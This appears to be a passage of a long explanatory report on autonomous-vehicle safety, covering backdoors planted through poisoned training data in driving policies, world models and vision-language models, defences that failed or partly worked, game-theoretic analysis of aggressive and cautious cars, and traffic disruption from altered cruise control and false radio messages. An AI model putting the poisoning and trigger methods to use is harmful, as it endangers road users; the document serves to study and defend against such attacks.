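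The experiment ran only in a simulator, which gave the policy processed information about its surroundings instead of raw sensor data. A real car would have to perceive the other cars' movements accurately enough to set off the backdoor. After the researchers trained the policy to ignore movements that merely resembled the trigger, such movements caused failures in at most 13% of trips. This training would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident, but might also make the trigger harder to reproduce in real traffic.

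Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, attacked a different part of the system, the video world model. Some new driving software uses such a model to predict how the scene in front of the car will develop, and a separate planner uses the prediction to choose a path. The researchers poisoned only the world model's training data. When a certain kind of road user came towards the car, the model predicted that this person would disappear, leaving the road clear. The planner, which they had trained on clean data, then tended to drive on.

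They altered 5% of the roughly 28,000 training clips, or about 1,400. On clips containing the trigger, the world model removed the road user from its prediction 92.5% of the time, and the planner kept going when it should have slowed or stopped 90.3% of the time. Both happened in 86.2% of cases. Without the trigger, the quality of the predicted video and the accuracy of the planned paths stayed close to those of a clean model.

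The 90.3% figure probably overstates how often the false predictions made the planner drive on. In the 7.5% of cases where the road user remained visible in the prediction, the planner still drove on more than half the time ((90.3 − 86.2)/7.5 ≈ 55%). The backdoor may have corrupted information that the predicted video did not show, or the planner may sometimes have ignored such road users even without the backdoor. The test also used recorded video rather than a real car, so the planned path had no effect on what happened next. A car on the road would replan many times as the person came closer, and a separate emergency braking system might activate.

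Other researchers have attacked vision-language models, which take in camera images and produce text. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) reports that an everyday object caused such a model to output instructions for sudden acceleration in 92% of cases, with false activations in 0.3% of real-world data. If a car ran the model once a second, that rate would produce a false activation about every five and a half minutes, and the developers would notice long before they sold the car.

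*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) improved on this, with an average success rate of 90% and no false activations when just 2.5% of the data was poisoned. But finding no false activations in a test does not rule them out on the road. A test of 1,000 images, for instance, could still produce none if the true rate were as high as 0.3%.

An attacker might also use a backdoor to slow a car's decisions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, trained two models to begin their answers with long, irrelevant text when a faint visual pattern appeared. They used a dataset of questions about driving scenes, again with no real car. The attack worked in 0% to 46% of cases, depending on the model, pattern and text, and the models mostly kept answering normally without the trigger. In one example,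 the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. A model that normally needs 177 words to answer is already too slow for emergency braking, so this backdoor would matter mainly for slower decisions, such as choosing a route round an obstruction.

### Looking for backdoors

Ordinary test driving is unlikely to reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger, even though an attacker who knew the trigger could create it at any time. Suppose a trigger occurs by chance once in a billion miles on average. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and there would be about a 76% chance that the trigger had never appeared in that distance (e^−0.271 ≈ 0.76).

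Researchers have therefore tried to detect poisoned data, make training less sensitive to it, or block triggers while the model runs. The last two rows of the table come from *AttackVLA* (2025), which tested models that control robots, not cars.

| Study | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Look for training examples that stand out statistically inside the model | Could not separate poisoned examples from genuine ones |
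| Wang and colleagues | Group examples by the internal activity they cause | Could not separate them |
| Chen and colleagues | Smooth the recorded movements before training | Failures fell from 100% to 21–31% for sudden braking but stayed at 100% for sudden left turns |
| Chen and colleagues | Limit each example's influence and add noise during training | Failures stayed at 100% |
| *AttackVLA* | Have a language model screen instructions for triggers | The attack still succeeded about 55% of the time |
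| *AttackVLA* | Add safety instructions to the prompt | Stopped the attack, but the robot also failed all its normal tasks |

The first two methods depend on poisoned examples looking unusual, but Wang and colleagues had deliberately chosen triggers that resembled normal traffic, so the methods had little to detect. Smoothing helped against braking but not against turning, which the researchers suspect is because a turn involves both speed and steering. A developer would not know in advance which action an attacker had chosen, so they could not easily rely on this partial protection.

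Retraining a model on clean data may not remove a backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) put backdoors into the parts of robot models that later training changes least, and the backdoors largely survived extensive retraining on clean data. If driving models behave the same way, a carmaker that downloads a model with a backdoor could not count on removing it by training the model further on its own recordings.

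Carmakers have a better chance of keeping poisoned data out in the first place. They can record where each example came from, have a second company check a sample of the labels, and restrict who can change a model. They can also train two policies on data from separate suppliers and look for scenes where the two disagree sharply. This comparison would reveal a backdoor from one supplier if the trigger appeared in the scenes tested. Independent checks inside the car can block some dangerous commands, such as a sudden turn towards an obstacle, even if nobody knows what caused them.

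There are no public reports of a backdoor in a production driving system, but this is only mildly reassuring because outsiders cannot examine the models or their training data. The difficulty of such attacks is a better reason to think they are rare. An attacker would have to get poisoned data past the developer's checks, hope that the backdoor survived every later round of training, and then create the trigger on a real road. There are easier ways to crash a single car. A backdoor would be more attractive to someone who wanted to affect a whole fleet, since every car with the same policy would respond to the same trigger.

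## What happens when aggressive cars meet cautious ones

An aggressive car gains time only when others give way to it. If most cars on a road are cautious, driving aggressively is an advantage, and more drivers or manufacturers may take it up. If many cars are already aggressive, they often meet each other and lose more from the conflicts than they gain in time. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can predict the share of aggressive cars at which this process would settle. In the simplest model, adding cars that always yield does not reduce conflicts until such cars are very common, because the remaining drivers become more aggressive. Most of the research consists of models and simulations, and there is little direct evidence of how people treat cautious cars on real roads.

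### Two cars and one gap

John Maynard Smith and other biologists developed the hawk-dove game in the 1970s to explain why animals often settle disputes without a fight. It also fits two cars heading for the same gap. An aggressive car goes for the gap regardless, and a cautious car gives way to it. V is the value of going first, and C is the average loss from a conflict, in which both cars go for the gap. Most conflicts end in hard braking and a few in a crash. V and C must be in the same units, such as seconds of delay.

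| First car | Second car | First car's payoff | Second car's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | (V − C)/2 | (V − C)/2 |
| Aggressive | Cautious | V | 0 |
| Cautious | Aggressive | 0 | V |
| Cautious | Cautious | V/2 | V/2 |

When both cars are cautious, chance decides which goes first, so each gets V/2 on average. When both are aggressive, each is equally likely to win the gap or to suffer the loss C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average.

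Suppose cars meet at random and a share p of them are aggressive. An aggressive car then gets p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average, and a cautious car gets (1 − p)V/2. The difference between them simplifies to (V − pC)/2. Aggression therefore pays when p is below V/C and loses when p is above it. If drivers tend to copy whatever works better, the aggressive share settles at V/C. (If C is smaller than V, every driver does best by being aggressive.)

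With V = 10 and C = 100, the stable share of aggressive cars is 10%. Both cars are then aggressive in 10% × 10% = 1% of meetings, so the expected loss per meeting is 1% × 100 = 1. In general, this loss is (V/C)² × C = V²/C.

### How better crash avoidance can backfire

If better automatic braking cuts C from 100 to 20, each conflict does less harm. But aggression also becomes less risky, so more drivers take it up.

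| | C = 100 | C = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable aggressive share | 10% | 50% |
| Meetings that end in conflict | 1% | 25% |
| Expected loss per meeting | 1 | 5 |
| Average payoff per car | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The number of crashes can rise too. If a crash costs 10,000 and other conflicts cost nothing, C = 100 means that one conflict in 100 ends in a crash, and C = 20 means one in 500. At the stable shares, lowering C from 100 to 20 raises crashes from 1 to 5 in every 10,000 meetings, even though each conflict is one-fifth as likely to end in a crash.

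This result depends on drivers adapting fully. If the aggressive share stayed at 10% after the improvement, the expected loss would fall from 1 to 0.2. The share would have to more than double, to about 22%, for the loss to return to 1. Habit, law and decency may keep it from rising that far. Drivers also have to notice that conflicts now do less harm, which is hard when crashes are rare. But a manufacturer could measure the change in its own data and adjust its driving policy accordingly.

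### Adding cars that always yield

Now suppose some self-driving cars always yield. As long as there are few of them, other drivers respond by becoming more aggressive, until the aggressive share of all cars is back at V/C. With V = 10 and C = 100, the results are as follows.

| Cars that always yield | Aggressive share of the other cars | Aggressive share of all cars | Meetings that end in conflict |
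|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 95% | 100% | 5% | 0.25% |

The yielding cars start to reduce conflicts only when their share passes 1 − V/C, which is 90% here. At that point all the other cars are already aggressive, so no more can become aggressive. With C = 20, the threshold is 50%.

Beyond that point, a car also does better if it stops yielding. When 95% of cars always yield, an aggressive car gets 7.25 per meeting and a yielding one gets 4.75. An owner who tampered with a yielding car, or a manufacturer that sent out a more aggressive update, would gain 2.5 per meeting. Below 90%, they would gain nothing. The safety benefit therefore depends on keeping the yielding policy fixed when owners and manufacturers have an incentive to change it.

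Drivers can often tell which cars will yield, because robotaxis carry conspicuous sensors, but the table assumes they cannot. Suppose half of all cars always yield, and human drivers always push in front of those cars while treating each other as before. Conflicts then happen only between human drivers, so they fall from 1% of meetings to 0.25%. But human drivers now get 7.25 per meeting on average, while the yielding cars get only 2.5. In this model, recognisable cars would make the road safer, but their own passengers would be worse off and might switch to a company with pushier cars.

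### Right of way

The basic game leaves out traffic law, which usually gives one car priority. If all drivers insist on going first when they have priority and give way otherwise, there are no conflicts and each driver gets V/2 = 5 on average. A driver who always insisted would get 10 in the half of meetings where they had priority and (10 − 100)/2 = −45 in the other half, or −17.5 on average. Even if C were only 20, always insisting would average 2.5, which is still less than 5.

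Right-of-way rules work because drivers with priority use it. A car that gives way even when it has priority rewards people who ignore the rules. This is a good argument for assertive driving, separate from Waymo's point that passive cars disrupt traffic. A car can claim its turn at a four-way stop and still brake for someone who takes it illegally. However, if other drivers learn that the car will always brake, claiming its turn will not deter them for long.

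### Do people exploit cautious cars?

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball analysed a similar game between a pedestrian and an approaching car, in which each can keep going or yield. A pedestrian may wait for a human driver, who might not stop, but does best by crossing if the car is certain to stop. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could come to dominate streets full of self-driving cars, and that cities might respond with barriers or new priority rules. He based this on reasoning about incentives, not on observations of pedestrians meeting such cars.

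Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, model a cyclist at a zebra crossing where the law requires cyclists to dismount. They chose the payoffs, such as 20 for cycling across in front of a car that stops and −500 for a collision. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, where players choose at random with fixed odds, the cyclist rides out in front of a human driver about 6% of the time and in front of an automated car every time. Collisions still became less frequent as the share of automated cars rose over a million simulated rounds, because those cars always stopped.

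Michieli and Badia then gave the car priority and added a fine of 15 for cyclists who crossed in front of it. They also raised the cyclist's payoff for waiting from 3 to 15, reasoning that waiting was now the correct behaviour. With these changes, the cyclist always waited and the car always went. This suggests that changing the law could end the exploitation without making cars more aggressive. However, the fine was not enough by itself, because it cut the payoff for cycling past a stopped car from 20 to 5, which was still more than the original 3 for waiting. The researchers also assumed that every offender would pay the fine.

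Tennant, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles - Negotiating a Place on the Road*, surveyed 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries for the London School of Economics and the tyre company Goodyear. A quarter said they at least sometimes force their way in when two queues of traffic merge. Of these drivers, 64% were in the half of the sample that was more open to self-driving cars. The link is real but modest, since the figure would be about 50% if the two traits were unrelated.

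The remarks about bullying came from six focus groups of 48 people in total. A British participant said of self-driving cars, "They're going to stop and you're just going to nip round." TechRadar's *Road rage drivers will bully self-driving cars, suggests study* attributed such comments to drivers in the survey, which made them seem more representative than they were. The Irish Times' *Aggressive drivers see autonomous cars as easy prey* correctly attributed them to the focus groups. The LSE report gives no figure for the share of drivers who would exploit a self-driving car. Some participants also expected the opposite effect, that polite cars would make human drivers more polite.

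*Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles* (Tennant, Stares and Howard, 2019), a later paper on the same survey, confirmed that less sociable drivers viewed self-driving cars more favourably. It also pointed out that people adapt quickly to new technology in ways they don't foresee. Few respondents had ever encountered a self-driving car, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would behave around one.

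### What cutting in could do to traffic

Song (2026), in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, calculated how human drivers exploiting automated cars might affect a busy road. In the model, a human driver who wants to change lanes predicts how the car behind the gap will respond. An automated car brakes to restore its safety margin, while a human driver is assumed to hold their speed. The driver changing lanes so accepts a gap of 12 m in front of an automated car but wants about 23 m in front of a human-driven one.

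Song then fed this difference into a model of traffic flow on a 2 km road with a 500 m section where many cars change lanes. With equal numbers of automated and human-driven cars, the road's capacity fell from about 1,400 to 1,300 vehicles an hour, or 7%. The loss was greatest when about 45% of cars were automated, because there were then many automated cars to exploit and still many human drivers to exploit them. Capacity rose above its original level only when more than 85% of cars were automated.

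The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumption that each aggressive cut-in disturbs traffic for 20 seconds. When Song varied this duration from 5 to 25 seconds, the loss ranged from about 1% to 9%. The model probably also exaggerates the contrast between the two kinds of car, since human drivers often brake for someone cutting in. It simulates traffic flow without any observations from roads, and it does not estimate crashes.

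Song suggests that automated cars could shorten the gap ahead to less than 12 m in places where many drivers cut in. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), a 12 m gap gives a following time of 1.2 s, which may be reasonable for a car that reacts quickly. At 20 m/s it gives only 0.6 s, so the car would protect its place in the queue but have less time to react.

### When human drivers cancel the benefit

Automated cars could also try to help traffic as a whole, even if this slows their own passengers. Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, modelled this on a stretch of motorway where an entry ramp and an exit ramp are close together. Cars passing through in the lane next to the ramps can stay there, among the cars entering and leaving, or move to the inner lane. In the model, human drivers choose whichever lane is quicker for them, while automated cars choose the lane that reduces total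 delay.

Total delay often stayed flat as the share of automated cars rose, and fell only when the share passed certain thresholds. The likely reason is that human drivers adjust. If a few automated cars move over to relieve the outer lane, that lane gets faster, and some human drivers who would have moved over now stay in it. The automated cars reduce delay only once too few human drivers remain to offset their effect. These thresholds resemble the threshold of 1 − V/C in the hawk-dove game, although the two models share no equations and this one concerns delay instead of conflicts.

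Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, found a similar response in a model of crashes. In the model, a manufacturer chooses how much care its cars take, and human drivers then choose their own. More care reduces the chance and severity of a crash but takes effort or money. After a crash, the law divides the loss according to how far each side fell short of the required standard.

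As the share of automated cars rose to 70%, the manufacturer made its cars more careful, while human drivers became less careful. Human drivers also took less care around automated cars than around each other. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the consequences. The total crash rate still fell as automated cars became more common, so moral hazard offset only part of the benefit.

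These results are numerical examples with chosen cost functions, so their direction is more informative than their size. Di and colleagues tried to match the crash rates to real data but appear to have made an arithmetic error. They gave the rate for human drivers as 0.08, but 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents is a rate of about 0.008. The error inflates the human rate about tenfold in the comparison with Waymo, for which they calculated a rate of 0.0027.

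### Cars that learn by driving among each other

Researchers can also let simulated cars learn how to treat each other, instead of writing down payoffs and solving for a stable mix. This method is called self-play, and Sisask and colleagues used it on their map of Tartu. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained this way at Apple over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, without recordings of human drivers. One neural network controlled every road user, with up to 150 on a map at once.

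As in the Tartu experiment, each road user had its own random reward weights. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. No car could see another's weights, so each had to learn to drive among others whose style it did not know. The policy learned to merge in turn where several lanes narrowed to one.

In the best-known result, simulated cars drove continuously for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But for this test the researchers set every car's weights to prioritise safety and reduced the random disturbances in the simulator. The test therefore measured how safely cautious cars drive among each other, but not among aggressive ones.

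Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the policy in other kinds of simulated traffic, including 44,097 short scenarios whose starting positions came from Waymo's recordings of real roads. It had 187 collisions in these scenarios, of which the researchers judged only five to be avoidable and its own fault. They attributed most of the rest to the test, such as simulated vehicles that swerved into the car or scenarios that began with a collision already under way. The drivers around the car were software and could not learn to exploit it.

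The self-play experiment in Tartu gives a better picture of mixed driving styles because Sisask and colleagues counted collisions while the cars still had random weights. About 10% of the cars had a collision weight below 0.1, so avoiding collisions counted for very little in how they drove. Both cars were of this kind in only 1% of pairs, but these pairs accounted for 8% of collisions, which supports the idea that two aggressive cars are a dangerous combination.

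However, 49% of collisions involved at least one car that put almost no weight on avoiding a crash, even though only about 19% of pairs would include one (1 − 0.9²). Most of these collisions were therefore with a car that put more weight on it. In the hawk-dove game, a cautious car always gets out of the way safely. On real roads, avoiding a collision depends on both drivers, as Sisask and colleagues suggest, and a careful driver cannot always make up for a reckless one. The game is therefore likely to understate how much harm aggressive cars do to cautious ones.

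The Tartu cars also did not reliably follow right of way. In 63 test scenes, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a give-way line. They never collided, but in 59% of scenes the car on the main road let the other go first. When the researchers hid the line, the outcome changed in only one scene. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning the rule, which works only if everyone on the road has learned the same habits.

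A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. *SPACeR* (2025) argues more generally that policies trained by self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It proposes rewarding the policy for resembling a reference model of human behaviour. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) instead combines self-play with a small amount of human driving data. Both approaches should help cars fit in with human traffic, but copying people too closely could also bring back human drivers' rule-bending.

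### Would manufacturers start an arms race?

If aggressive cars gain time at the expense of cautious ones, each manufacturer might make its cars slightly more aggressive than its rivals' until every manufacturer is worse off. But manufacturers have reasons to hold back that individual drivers lack. A manufacturer's own cars meet each other on the road, and the company may have to pay for crashes and has a reputation to protect.

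Suppose one manufacturer makes a share s of all cars, and every other car always yields. If the manufacturer makes its whole fleet aggressive, each of its cars gains V/2 when it meets another maker's car and loses C/2 when it meets a car from the same maker. The change is a net gain only if (1 − s)V is greater than sC, so s must be below V/(V + C). With V = 10 and C = 100, the limit is about 9% of cars. With C = 20 it is 33%, so better crash avoidance, which lowers C, also weakens the restraint that comes from a manufacturer's cars meeting each other.

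A larger manufacturer could still gain by being aggressive some of the time. With C = 100, a company with a fifth of all cars would profit most by being aggressive in 20% of meetings, and a company with half of them would profit most at 5%. The share that matters is the company's share of local traffic. Waymo's cars are a tiny part of US traffic, but they may meet each other often on some streets in San Francisco.

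This restraint fails if the cars can recognise each other. A manufacturer could program them to take turns among themselves and push in front of everyone else. Its own cars would then never conflict, and it could gain from aggression whatever the size of its fleet, as long as enough other drivers gave way. Such cooperation might look like a safety feature, since cars that share their plans by radio can merge more smoothly. To detect the difference, an outsider would have to compare how the cars behave towards each other with how they behave towards other vehicles.

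Liability deters aggression by making conflicts more expensive for the manufacturer. Suppose human drivers lose 100 in a conflict and settle into a pattern where 10% drive aggressively. If a small manufacturer loses 500 in a conflict, because courts award more against a company and the car's records make fault easier to prove, each of its aggressive cars does 20 worse per meeting than a cautious one ((10 − 0.1 × 500)/2 = −20). If the manufacturer loses only 50, because victims and their insurers pay the rest, each aggressive car does 2.5 better per meeting than a cautious one.

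A manufacturer can escape much of the cost of aggressive driving. With supervised driver assistance, the human at the wheel is legally the driver. An aggressive car can also cause a crash without touching anyone, for instance by cutting in so sharply that the car behind brakes and is hit by a third car. The aggressive car may have left before anyone investigates. Near misses rarely lead to a claim.

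Di and colleagues examined some conditions in which a manufacturer would choose less care. In their model, care means the quality of a car's sensors, so it is not a direct measure of how assertively the car drives. When they made the manufacturer weigh production costs much more heavily than crash losses, its cars became less careful than human drivers, and road safety got worse as the share of automated cars rose towards 40%. With the original weights, the manufacturer's care fell slightly once its cars made up more than 70% of traffic, because there were fewer human drivers to collide with and better sensors no longer saved enough to cover their cost.

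Separate lanes for automated cars had a similar effect, since the manufacturer no longer had to consider crashes with human drivers. Below a 60% share, the total crash rate was higher with separate lanes than with mixed traffic. This result depends on the manufacturer taking less care as soon as the law and the road layout allow it.

Di and colleagues also compared three liability rules: one strict on manufacturers, one strict on human drivers, and one that minimised the total cost to society. The rule strict on manufacturers led to the fewest crashes. Human drivers took little care under this rule, but the manufacturer's extra care more than made up for it. When they also let crashes put off buyers, the same rule gave automated cars their largest market share, 36%, compared with 28% under the rule strict on human drivers.

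Concern for its reputation could restrain a manufacturer more than paying damages does, because it can lose a whole market after one crash. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of withholding information, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

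Di and colleagues modeled damage to a manufacturer's reputation as a loss of market share after crashes. When they made the public more sensitive to crashes, the share of automated cars fell from 79% to 33%, but the manufacturer's level of care barely changed. This is a weak test of whether reputation makes manufacturers more careful, because the manufacturer in the model, unlike a real company, does not seem to consider lost sales when it chooses how careful to be.

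But reputation can discourage aggressive driving only if people see the harm and know whose car caused it. A robotaxi that drags a pedestrian makes the news, while a cyclist who brakes hard because a robotaxi moved into the gap usually can't show how often that happens.

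## How a few altered cars could disturb many others

When a car brakes, the car behind has to brake too, and the slowdown can travel back through dozens of vehicles. It fades or grows depending on how each car responds to the one ahead, and in an automated car, software determines that response. In one experiment, a single well-controlled car smoothed the flow of traffic in a ring of about 20 vehicles. In simulations, altering 4% to 8% of the cars was enough to slow traffic or make it unstable. An attacker who could stop many cars at once might do more damage, and large numbers of cars in two robotaxi fleets have already stopped by accident.

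### A factor for each car

A line of cars has string stability if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from one car to the next. In the simplest model, each car multiplies the disturbance by a fixed factor. Suppose the first car slows by 1 m/s. With a factor of 1.1, the next car slows by 1.1 m/s, the one after that by 1.21 m/s, and the twentieth car behind the first by about 6.7 m/s (1.1²⁰). With a factor of 0.95, that same car slows by only about 0.36 m/s. A person watching just two adjacent cars would struggle to tell these cases apart.

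Following time has a large influence on this factor. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set following time to the car ahead, commonly uses a rule like this one:

acceleration = k₁ × (actual gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The desired gap is the following time T multiplied by the car's own speed, sometimes with a few metres added. The numbers k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to each error. *Attacker-Induced Traffic Flow Instability in a Stream of Automated Vehicles* (Dunn, 2015) gives a condition for a line of such cars to be string stable if they respond without delay, equivalent to k₁T² + 2k₂T > 2.

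Suppose k₁ is 0.1 and k₂ is 0.5, with time in seconds. A following time of 2 s gives 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, so the line is stable. A following time of 1 s gives 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so it is unstable. The line becomes unstable below about 1.7 s. If the first car speeds up and slows down every 35 seconds, each following car multiplies the swings in speed by about 0.94 at 2 s and 1.06 at 1 s. After 20 cars, the swings have shrunk to 30% of their original size in the first case and tripled in the second. Even without an attacker, a manufacturer could therefore turn cars that smooth traffic into cars that disrupt it just by shortening its fleet's following time.

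Some ordinary cars already amplify disturbances. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested the cruise control of seven 2018 models from two manufacturers and found all seven string unstable, meaning that a change in speed grows as it passes from car to car. They then drove seven identical cars in a line behind a lead car. When the lead car slowed by 6 mph, the last car slowed by 25 mph and its cruise control switched itself off. On average, each car increased the slowdown by about 23%.

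### Why real traffic behaves differently

A disturbance cannot grow forever. If traffic is moving at 20 m/s and the factor is 1.1, a slowdown of 1 m/s becomes a stop at the 32nd car behind the first. The cars behind can't go slower than that, so the disturbance travels back as a wave of stopping and starting. Speed limits and engine power also restrict how fast cars can catch up afterwards. Dunn's simulated cars had limits on speed and acceleration, which stopped their oscillations from growing.

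A driver who leaves a slowing lane opens a gap that absorbs some of the disturbance, but may start a new disturbance in the lane they join. When aggressive and cautious cars compete for gaps, their lane changes can therefore also cause disturbances.

Human drivers can also see brake lights several cars ahead and ease off before the car in front of them slows, whereas the cruise-control rule above uses only the gap to that car and its speed. Drivers also vary how closely they follow. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, studied a line of 25 human-driven cars in Hefei, China, and found that disturbances died out. At higher speeds, the longest gaps drivers left grew faster than a fixed following time would predict. The researchers suggest that this extra room let drivers absorb a slowdown without braking sharply.

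Zhou and colleagues then simulated a line of cars using commercial cruise control behind a similar leader, and six waves of slow traffic formed. In matched simulations, such waves raised fuel use to 2.7 to 5 times the level in smoother traffic. The researchers had no real line of 25 cruise-control cars to compare with the human drivers, so part of the difference could come from the model. The result also applies to simple cruise control, not to automated driving systems, which can track many vehicles at once.

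A disturbance causes a collision when a car closes the gap to the car ahead before matching its speed. Suppose the first car brakes at 2 m/s² and each car behind has to brake 10% harder than the one in front of it. The fifteenth car behind the first would have to brake at about 8.4 m/s², close to the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road. The cars behind it cannot brake much harder, so whether they avoid a collision depends on the gap they have left. A short following time makes a disturbance more likely to grow and leaves less room to brake when it arrives.

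A driver who misjudges a wave in a slow queue may dent a bumper. The danger is greater at the back of the queue, where cars arriving at motorway speed meet stationary ones.

### Automated cars that calm traffic

In Stern, Cui and colleagues' *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), 21 or 22 cars drove around a 260-metre ring. The researchers told the drivers to follow safely but to close any gap that opened. Stop-and-go waves appeared within three minutes in every run, even though there was no obstacle. The researchers then switched one car to software that tried to hold a steady speed close to the traffic's average, slowing down only when safety required it.

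The table shows the results of the most successful run as the researchers changed this one car's target speed. The variation in speed is the standard deviation across all 21 cars.

| Target speed of the controlled car | Variation in speed | Sharp braking per vehicle-km | Fuel per 100 km | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control, wave present | 3.31 m/s | 8.58 | 24.6 litres | 1,827 |
| 6.5 m/s | 1.69 m/s | 3.45 | 18.0 litres | 1,780 |
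| 7.0 m/s | 0.67 m/s | 0.21 | 15.0 litres | 1,915 |
| 7.5 m/s | 0.64 m/s | 0.12 | 14.1 litres | 2,085 |
| 8.0 m/s | 1.56 m/s | 2.50 | 17.7 litres | 1,952 |

With a target speed of 7.5 m/s, the controlled car matched the average speed of the traffic and almost never had to brake. When the target rose to 8.0 m/s, the car kept catching up with the one ahead, and the wave returned. This increase of 0.5 m/s (1.8 km/h) in one car's target speed raised the rate of sharp braking across the ring about twentyfold, though traffic was still smoother than with no control.

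When a trained human driver followed the same strategy, variation in speed fell by about half, so the method does not depend on superhuman reactions. In a third run, software that calculated the target speed itself also cut the variation by about half, but slightly fewer cars got round the ring per hour.

A ring road exaggerates the benefit because nobody can overtake or leave. In November 2022, researchers put 100 automated cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where the road has four lanes in each direction. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports on one of these cars, which used its own control software. The variance in speed (the square of the standard deviation) was 50% lower over the 1.4 km behind this car than in front of it. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 m back, and oscillations reappeared after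 about 600 m.

On the same measure, the best result on the ring was a drop of about 96% (1 − (0.64/3.31)²). The motorway effect was much weaker, though still large for a single car. But the motorway result comes from one car on one morning, and traffic ahead of a car can differ from traffic behind it for reasons unrelated to that car.

### Altered cars that disturb traffic

Dunn simulated the opposite case, in which someone has altered a few cars in a line of 100 automated ones to amplify disturbances. The line remained stable with 6% of the cars altered but not with 8%. The simulation had only one lane, so cars could not move out from behind an altered one.

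The factor model helps explain why so few altered cars are enough to make disturbances grow. Suppose that, in a line of 100 cars, each normal car multiplies a disturbance by 0.95 and each altered car doubles it (these factors are illustrative, not Dunn's). With six altered cars, the disturbance at the end of the line is 2⁶ × 0.95⁹⁴ ≈ 0.5 times its original size. With eight, it is 2⁸ × 0.95⁹² ≈ 2.3 times. Each altered car cancels the damping of about 13 normal ones. If the normal cars had a factor of 0.90 instead, the line could include about 13 altered cars before disturbances grew, so following distances that damp disturbances strongly also protect against tampering.

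Gunter, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance*, simulated traffic in a more realistic setting, about 3 km of a real US interstate with four to five lanes, entry and exit ramps, and drivers who could change lanes. One car in five used adaptive cruise control, and humans drove the rest. The researchers assumed that an attacker had altered the cruise control in 1% to 4% of all cars, making them brake briefly at random but not hard enough to cause a crash.

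In moderate congestion, average speed fell by up to about 7%, but almost as many cars got through. In dense traffic, up to 3% fewer cars got through, but the effect on speed was unclear, perhaps because dense traffic was already full of waves. The weaker versions of the attack had little effect except in dense traffic. These losses are modest, comparable to an ordinary bad day on the road, but an attacker could impose them every day and on many roads.

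Such an attack would also be hard to notice. Gunter and colleagues trained a detector on the speeds of cars in normal traffic, which a road authority might collect from drivers' phones. It caught at most 11% of the altered cars, and in the worst cases it also flagged 2% of the normal ones. On a road with 100,000 cars a day, that would be about 2,000 false alarms daily. When the researchers made the attack much stronger, the detector found groups of cars that were behaving oddly, but could not tell which cars were causing the trouble and which were reacting to it. Checking each car's software is therefore likely to work better than watching how the car drives.

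### False messages between cars

Cars that exchange radio messages can follow each other more closely, in groups called platoons, because each car receives a message when the one ahead brakes and doesn't have to detect the braking itself. Gunter and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which changing a few cars made a whole platoon unstable. In similar simulations of cruise control without radio messages, traffic was slower than it would have been with human drivers, so compromised automation may be worse than no automation.

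False messages could cause harm even when the cars that receive them are unaltered. Bapp, Becker and colleagues, in *A Non-Invasive Cyberrisk in Cooperative Driving*, consider a device that makes a human-driven car appear to be an automated one willing to cooperate. An automated car that meets an obstacle might then move into the oncoming lane, relying on a message that the other car will make room. The human driver would not know about the message. The researchers tested a related scenario in a virtual-reality simulator, where drivers coped in clear weather but had accidents or near misses in rain and low sun.

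The main defence is a system of digital certificates. Each genuine radio unit signs its messages, and other cars ignore messages without a valid signature. If someone misuses a certificate, the issuing authority can revoke it and tell all cars to stop trusting it. This would limit how long an attack could last, but it would not prevent crashes that happen before the certificate is revoked. Bapp and colleagues therefore propose a second check using light signals, which a camera can link to a particular vehicle. A simpler precaution is for a car to reduce its safety margin in response to a message only when its own sensors confirm that the other car is behaving as the message described.

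*Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles* (Li, Liu and Yang, 2025) simulated six ways of corrupting the information that a car's cruise control receives. Electric cars had smaller swings in speed than petrol and diesel cars and recovered faster once the attack ended. The study covered only simulated cars on a ring road, but it suggests that the same false data can do more harm in some vehicles than in others.

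### Hacked cars stopped at random in Manhattan

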